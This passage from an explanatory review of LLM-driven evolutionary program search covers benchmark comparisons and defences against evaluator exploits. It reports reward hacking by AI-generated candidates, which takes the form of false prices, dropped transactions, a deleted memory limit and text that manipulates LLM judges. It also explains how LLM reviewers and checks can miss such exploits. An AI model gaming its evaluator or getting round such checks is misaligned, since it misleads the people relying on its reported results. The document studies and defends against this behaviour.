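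A low rate of false programs per run gives little protection when someone keeps only the best of many runs. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 scheduling runs, or one in twenty, ended with a schedule of one transaction per workload. At that rate, the chance of at least one such run is 14 per cent with three runs, 40 per cent with ten and 87 per cent with 40. The false program is then selected, because it scores far above any valid one.

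The price exploit on Cloudcast shows the limits of an audit. The program has to plan routes through a given network, but the evaluator took the price of each connection from the plan. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and list a fraction of its true cost. Such a plan passed the check for complete delivery, and running it again gave the same false price. The researchers caught the exploit only by comparing the network in the plan with the real one. One of these plans had been EvoX's top result, and removing it reduced the advantage over sampling from 1.08 to 1.05.

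An audit finds only the failures that its second test can detect. Private contest tests reveal programs that are too closely adapted to the public inputs, but they miss a gap in the scoring rule if the public tests use the same rule. The rates in the table are therefore minimum figures. Seven of the winning Cloudcast programs could not be rerun, so nobody knows whether they were valid.

Rescoring also can't show what a search would have found with a better evaluator. The IBM researchers dropped three scheduling runs because candidates that used the exploit had filled the top ranks. If the check had been complete from the start, those runs would have continued from other parents and might have ended with good schedules. Qi and colleagues could find this out for GenProg because they repeated the searches.

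### Evolution against independent sampling

Researchers often justify evolution by showing that it beats independent sampling with the same number of programs. Oved and colleagues object that each evolutionary proposal uses more tokens, the short pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent and several other programs, and it grows as the programs get longer. They measured between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per evolutionary proposal, depending on the method and task, and between 4,000 and 6,000 per independent sample. A budget of 40 million tokens is thus enough for about 8,000 samples at 5,000 tokens each, but only about 1,400 proposals at 28,000.

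Methods also differ in how many tokens they use per proposal. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many as OpenEvolve, so a comparison with equal numbers of proposals gives it nearly twice the token budget. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of model calls hardly corrects this, because later calls are longer.

The next table shows the ratio of the best evolutionary score to the best sampling score, for equal numbers of tokens and after the audit. Each range covers the three search methods. The last column repeats the comparison with a different model.

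| Task | Tokens per proposal, relative to a sample | Score ratio, GPT-5 mini | Score ratio, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

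With GPT-5 mini, evolution won by 5 per cent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, though one of these was too close to call. It won by 23 to 28 per cent on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that solutions to the Heilbronn problem can be improved through a long series of steps, so editing a good program continues to help. *FML-bench* (2026) also found that the best strategy depends on the task. Among six agents for machine-learning research, a simple one that always built on its best result nearly matched the best of the more elaborate ones. Tree search and evolution tended to do better where chances to improve were rare.

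The abstract of the IBM paper calls the advantage of evolution "often an accounting artifact", but the paper's figures suggest that exploits explain more of it than accounting does. After the audit, the average ratio was 1.09 for equal numbers of proposals and 1.07 for equal numbers of tokens. Switching from proposals to tokens brought only one more of the 15 combinations within 5 per cent. Removing the false schedules, however, cut one ratio from 5.06 to 1.02.

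The limited budget also favours sampling, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge. They could compare the two methods only up to the cost of the 8,000 samples, which covers about a fifth of the evolutionary search. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks. Doubling the number of samples added nothing on circle packing and 1.4 per cent on the Heilbronn problem, but 3.6 per cent on Cloudcast. The evolutionary scores were still rising, so the researchers describe their margins as lower bounds.

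A small percentage difference can also matter a great deal. In circle packing, the evolutionary score of about 2.63 is 1.04 times the best sample's score, which is therefore roughly 2.53. The simple grid described earlier reaches 2.5414, so the 4 per cent difference is about as large as the gap between that grid and the world record.

Results with Gemini 2.5 Flash weaken the general claim further. Evolution's average advantage on the three systems tasks was 30 per cent, and on Cloudcast it rose from almost nothing to more than 50 per cent. How much evolution helps evidently depends on the model as well as the task. All three models are small or fast, so stronger models could give different results.

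Token counts also leave out the time spent on evaluation. If independent sampling gets six times as many attempts, the evaluator has to run six times as often, so sampling looks most attractive when the evaluator is very fast.

### How the number of runs changes the ranking

A fixed budget of candidates can be split into many short runs or a few long ones. In the September paper, Oved and colleagues used the same set-up of 40 runs with 200 candidates each to calculate the expected best score for every combination of run number and run length. With 800 candidates, a tenth of the full budget, the best choice on PRISM was 4 runs of 196 candidates for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 for OpenEvolve.

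The ranking of the methods also depended on the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one run and first with 40. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40. Such reversals occur because keeping the best of many runs favours a method with uneven results. Suppose one method always scores 50, while another has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 70 on each run and otherwise scores 40. The second method averages 43 on a single run, which is below 50, but its best score from ten runs averages about 59.5.

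Exploits have this uneven pattern too, and they affected some of the September results. AdaEvolve ranked first on transaction scheduling with a single run, averaging 4,766. If both of its one-transaction runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which would rank last. The paper also gives 40 candidates as the best run length for AdaEvolve on this task, probably because the exploit appeared early and no legitimate program could beat it. EvoX's lead on Cloudcast is also uncertain, since the October audit found that its top result was a plan with a false price. The reversal on the Heilbronn problem is more trustworthy because the evaluator checks its output, but EvoX's lead there with 40 runs is only 0.7 per cent.

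## Trials of evaluators that are harder to satisfy wrongly

An audit finds false results after a search has ended, when much of the computing may already have gone into variants of an exploit. Researchers have also tried to make evaluators harder to exploit during the search. Most of their remedies have a clear rationale, but few studies compare otherwise identical searches with and without one.

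### Tests that evolve with the programs

A fixed set of tests becomes less useful as a search goes on. Once nearly every program passes a test, that test no longer distinguishes good programs from mediocre ones. Any case the set leaves out also goes untested for the whole run. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, dealt with both problems by evolving the tests as well.

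His programs were sorting networks, fixed sequences of steps that each compare two items in a list and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The goal was to sort any 16 items with as few comparisons as possible. Human designers had reduced the number from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

Hillis placed two populations on the same grid, one of networks and one of test sets of 10 to 20 lists each. A network scored points for the lists it sorted correctly, and the test set at the same position scored points for the lists the network got wrong. If many networks shared a weakness, test sets that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage.

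The best network found with ordinary tests needed 65 comparisons, while the best found with evolving tests needed 61, one more than the best human design. Both searches started from networks whose first 32 comparisons came from known designs.

Hillis does not say how many runs he made. The runs with ordinary tests lasted up to 5,000 generations, while some with evolving tests lasted tens of thousands. More time might not have closed the gap, because searches with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. Hillis also tried varying the tests without evolving them but gives no results for this, so some of the gain may come just from varying them.

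The evolving tests also made evaluation faster, since each network had to sort only 10 to 20 lists per generation. A complete test uses all 65,536 possible lists of 16 zeros and ones. A network that sorts all of these correctly will sort any 16 items, so there is no need to try all 21 trillion orders of 16 different items. The small test sets can guide the search and the complete test can check the final network, though few other kinds of program have a complete test this short.

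Evolving tests can become so hard that every network fails all of them. All networks then have the same score, so selection has no basis for choosing between them. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addresses this problem, known as disengagement, by making the tests less severe. For example, a test set might score highest when a network fails three quarters of its lists rather than all of them. The search then favours tests that are hard but still separate better networks from worse ones. Results on a simple model and on sorting networks suggest that this helps.

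The two populations can also go through repeated cycles without improving. If the tests concentrate on one kind of list, the networks may gradually lose the ability to sort another kind. The tests then shift to the second kind, the networks recover that ability and lose the first, and the cycle repeats. Hillis considers constant change an advantage because it keeps the search from getting stuck. But a score against changing tests doesn't show whether the networks are improving overall, so the user also needs a fixed test. Keeping some old tests in use makes such cycles less likely but makes evaluations longer.

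Evolving the tests changes the inputs but not the rule for judging the output. An evaluator that checks only whether the output is sorted would still accept the empty list from the GenProg case, however hard the tests become.

### Exact checks and proofs

A stricter rule for judging the output can close some of these gaps. AlphaEvolve's programs for matrix multiplication search for procedures made up of numerical coefficients, and ordinary computer arithmetic may produce 0.4998 where the correct value is 0.5. The resulting procedure is only approximately correct. Some approximate procedures need fewer multiplications than the best known exact ones, so a search that accepted small errors could report a false record. Novikov and colleagues therefore round every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer during evaluation, so that the result can be checked exactly.

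The rounding takes almost no time, but it rejects correct procedures that need other fractions, such as one third. To reduce these rejections, Novikov and colleagues ask the LLM for programs that produce nearly whole numbers. One evolved program added a penalty for coefficients far from an integer or half-integer, so the strict check also influenced how the programs searched.

Rounding works only if the answer consists of simple numbers, whereas exact arithmetic is more general. Exact arithmetic stores one tenth as the fraction 1/10. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores a close approximation, and small errors can build up over many steps. Exact arithmetic is slower because the fractions get longer. For example, the sum of 1/3, 1/7 and 1/11 has a denominator of 231.

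A user can save this slower check for the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best proven upper limit on the exponent ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. This exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n by n matrices grows with n. About 60 per cent of the gain came from a new optimisation method, and the rest from using AlphaEvolve to refine it.

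The improvement is only 0.000162, and the calculation has about 7 million adjustable numbers, so accumulated rounding errors could cast doubt on it. Dupont and colleagues used ordinary arithmetic during the search, at about five GPU-hours per run, then checked the final result separately with exact fractions. One quantity in the calculation has no exact formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound. This approximation is safe because its error can only make the claimed limit on ω worse.

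Formal proof is stronger still. A proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof, can confirm that a program sorts lists of any length, whereas tests cover a finite number of lists. But a proof guarantees only the stated property. If that property is that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, the proof does not show how fast the program runs.

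Proofs also add work, because someone has to state the property precisely and the search has to find a proof as well as a program. For some tasks, there is no general method for checking correctness. Cheng and colleagues give the example of rewriting database queries to run faster. No program can decide in every case whether the new query gives the same results as the old one.

### Limits on what a candidate can change

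A strict check is little use if a candidate can switch it off. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the LLM could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small edits. In the model-placement task described earlier, the LLM deleted the memory limit. This caused an error when the program ran, but the program caught the error and carried on.

Cheng and colleagues don't say how often exploits occurred under either rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. Restricting edits takes no extra computing, but it may exclude good programs with a very different structure. If a search needs full rewrites, Cheng and colleagues advise first removing any code it does not have to change.

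Cheng and colleagues believe that small edits also kept OpenEvolve's code simple and helped it cope with noisy data in a task on correcting faulty network measurements. OpenEvolve produced a program of 174 lines, while GEPA's had 868. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the programs, OpenEvolve's average score was 0.954 and GEPA's was 0.850, but the gap was much smaller with GPT-5 (0.930 and 0.916). The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the small edits.

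Edit limits protect the evaluator's code but do not fix an incomplete rule. The program that gave zero weight to 97 per cent of a model's experts did so through its output, which it was supposed to choose. The schedules that left out most of their transactions were also output that a program was supposed to choose.

### A second reviewer

Another approach is to have an LLM check each program for cheating. In Vesper, the search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), a separate agent reads each candidate's code after the evaluator has scored it and decides whether the code solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. A flagged candidate can't become a parent. Because the agent inspects the code rather than its output, it may catch exploits that the evaluator misses.

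Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles, with a budget of 40 million tokens per experiment. They used two OpenAI models to write the programs, and the smaller one did all the reviewing. In half of the set-ups, the agents could look up the results of earlier attempts. The table gives the average number of candidates over two runs and the best valid score from either run.

| Model writing the programs | Access to earlier results | Candidates without review | Candidates with review | Share flagged | Best score without review | Best score with review |
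|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 742 | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | 101 | 0% | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 90 | 87 | 0% | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that review improved the results with the larger model, but the scores they report with review were tied in one set-up and lower in the other. With the smaller model, scores were lower with review in both set-ups. Review used tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates, and the larger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with review. Two runs per set-up are too few to show whether this caused the lower scores.

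Without review, the larger model's runs did produce exploits, and the highest raw score was over 10 billion. Such a score is impossible. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so πΣrᵢ² ≤ 1, and the sum of 26 radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues removed all scores above 3 from the unreviewed runs before reporting the best. This rule takes no tokens and can't reject a valid packing, but it misses any exploit that scores 3 or less.

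The score of 2.63599 is slightly above Packomania's record of 2.635983, most likely because the evaluator tolerated tiny overlaps. A reviewer looking for cheating would have no reason to object, because such packings follow the evaluator's rules.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The smaller model's highest raw scores were all plausible, which fits this conclusion, but the evidence comes from two models and one task.

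They do not report how often the reviewer was wrong, and this can't be worked out from the share of candidates it flagged. Suppose 80 of 1,000 candidates are exploits, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the legitimate programs. It flags 118 candidates, of which 72 are exploits and 46 are legitimate. The other eight exploits get through. If their scores are high, they become parents, and the search produces more programs of a kind that the reviewer misses. The 46 legitimate programs may include some of the best, since an unusual method can look suspicious.

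Circle packing would be a good task for measuring these errors, because exact geometric checks can show which candidates are valid. With those checks, however, the task hardly needs a reviewer. A reviewer would be more valuable in tasks where nobody can write every condition in code, but its errors are also harder to measure there.

### LLMs as judges of quality

AlphaEvolve can also use an LLM to grade programs on qualities such as simplicity. The search can use the grades as an additional score or discard programs that fail to meet a criterion. Novikov and colleagues do not report how reliable the grades are.

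Using the judge's grade only as a filter is probably safer than using it as a score. When the grade is a score, every extra point makes a program more likely to become a parent, so the search will favour anything that raises the grade, including a persuasive comment in the code. With a filter, a program can still pass by misleading the judge, but it gains nothing from a higher grade once it has passed.

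In the puzzle with the three guards and the game with the hidden function, programs evolved to manipulate the LLM inside the evaluator. Stronger models might be harder to manipulate than the inexpensive ones those evaluators used. But the manipulation did not require access to the LLM's inner workings, only wordings that raised the score.

An LLM judge that grades typical programs accurately can do much worse on the programs it grades highest, because selecting for high grades also selects for programs the judge has overrated. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and ordinary accuracy tests don't measure it. In the EvoTrace study, for example, an LLM's labels for code edits usually matched a human's, but no search had selected those edits for their labels. A better test would compare the judge's grades with people's grades on the winning programs.

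LLM advice during a search has had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues describe a system in which an LLM periodically summarises what has worked and recommends what to try next. In the model-placement task, its advice moved the search from a stalled approach to a better one. In the data-transfer task, it recommended sending more data over the same connections to save money, but did not account for the congestion this causes, and scores fell.

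A simple measurement can sometimes replace the judge. Cheng and colleagues suggest penalising the number of lines of code, mainly to discourage programs that store answers for known tests. A line count is exact and flattering comments can't improve it, but a short program can still be hard to understand.

### Revising the objective during the search

The remedies so far keep the same goal and enforce it better. A search can also change what it optimises when the results show that something is missing. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, describe a system for this called SAGA. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and LLM agents repeat four steps:

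1. A planner proposes measurable objectives and their weights.
2. An implementer writes code that calculates a score for each objective.
3. An optimiser searches for candidates that score well.
4. An analyser examines the candidates for weaknesses and reports them to the planner.

People can take part in the planning and analysis, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the agents.

Du and colleagues compared SAGA with its optimiser alone, which kept the initial objectives. In a search for antibiotics, the optimiser alone found molecules with high predicted activity but poor scores for drug-likeness, a measure of how closely a molecule resembles known medicines. SAGA's analyser identified a trade-off between activity and drug-likeness, and also found too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added objectives for both problems, and more molecules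 then passed the researchers' tests, which the search never had access to.

A chemical engineering task shows the same effect more simply. When the search rewarded only product purity, it designed plants with useless equipment, because extra equipment didn't lower the score. After SAGA added objectives for cost and material flow, the designs became simpler and purity remained close to ideal.

Du and colleagues also had some of SAGA's designs tested in the laboratory. Of 28 molecules, four inhibited the growth of *E. coli* by more than 80 per cent, but only when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. One of the four also had little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. Of 24 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) designed to attach to a protein involved in cancer, three did. The tests don't show whether revising the objectives helped, because they did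 not include designs from a search with fixed objectives.

The main objection is that revising an objective requires a standard for judging whether the new one is better. SAGA's standard comes from the user's description of the goal and from the LLM's knowledge of what chemists and biologists usually care about. This works well for common omissions such as drug-likeness. But the researchers' hidden tests also measured drug-likeness, so success on them partly shows that the LLM guessed what experts would check. It is weaker evidence about requirements that both the LLM and the experts overlook. The consensus ranking of many objectives has a similar weakness, because objectives that agree may share the same mistake.

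Revising the objectives also makes progress harder to measure, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable. Each new objective adds computation and can introduce a new gap between the score and the intended goal. SAGA also relies on objectives that a computer can evaluate, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. A goal that only an experiment can test therefore still needs people or an automated laboratory.

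### Where to place a costly check

Nearly all of these checks slow down evaluation or reject some good candidates, so it matters how often a search uses them. Suppose that a search produces n candidates, that a quick evaluation takes a time e, and that a thorough check takes a time C. Checking every candidate takes n·(e + C) in total. If the search instead checks only the k candidates that would become the new best, the total is

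n·e + k·C.

In most searches k is far smaller than n. A search that made no progress and produced candidates of random quality would have an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n new bests, or about 10 among 10,000 candidates. A search that improves step by step will have more.

Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, the quick evaluation takes 10 seconds and the thorough check takes an hour. During the run, 50 candidates score higher than the best one accepted so far. Of these, 40 are real improvements and 10 are exploits.

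| Candidates checked thoroughly | Number of checks | Total machine time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 10,028 hours |
| Every would-be new best | 50 | 78 hours |
| Every would-be new best and 1 per cent of the others | about 150 | about 178 hours |
| Only the final winner | 1 | 29 hours |

Checking only the candidates that would set a new best score takes less than 1 per cent of the time needed to check everything. It also focuses the checks on the scores most likely to be inflated. The IBM audit used the same rule.

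Checking only the final winner takes even less time, and it suited Dupont and colleagues because their quick calculation was already close to exact. It is risky when the evaluator has larger gaps. In the worst run of the IBM audit, one exploit filled the top ranks. A single check at the end would have revealed the exploit, but only after the search had used much of its budget on variants of it.

A search that checks each candidate that appears to set a new best score must also keep the exploits it finds from becoming parents. Otherwise their offspring can inherit the false score, and each of them will need its own check. If a third of the 10,000 candidates inherited a false score, checking them at an hour each would take more than 3,300 hours.

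The thorough check also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects one in 20 real improvements, the search loses about two of the 40. The search may lose others unnoticed, because a good program that the quick evaluator underrates never reaches the thorough check.

Some exploits also avoid the check. If a trick adds 5 per cent to the score of a mediocre program, the program may still rank below the best, so it is not checked and can become a parent. Random checks can catch some of these programs. If 200 candidates share the trick, randomly checking 1 per cent of all candidates has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. In the example, this adds about 100 hours.
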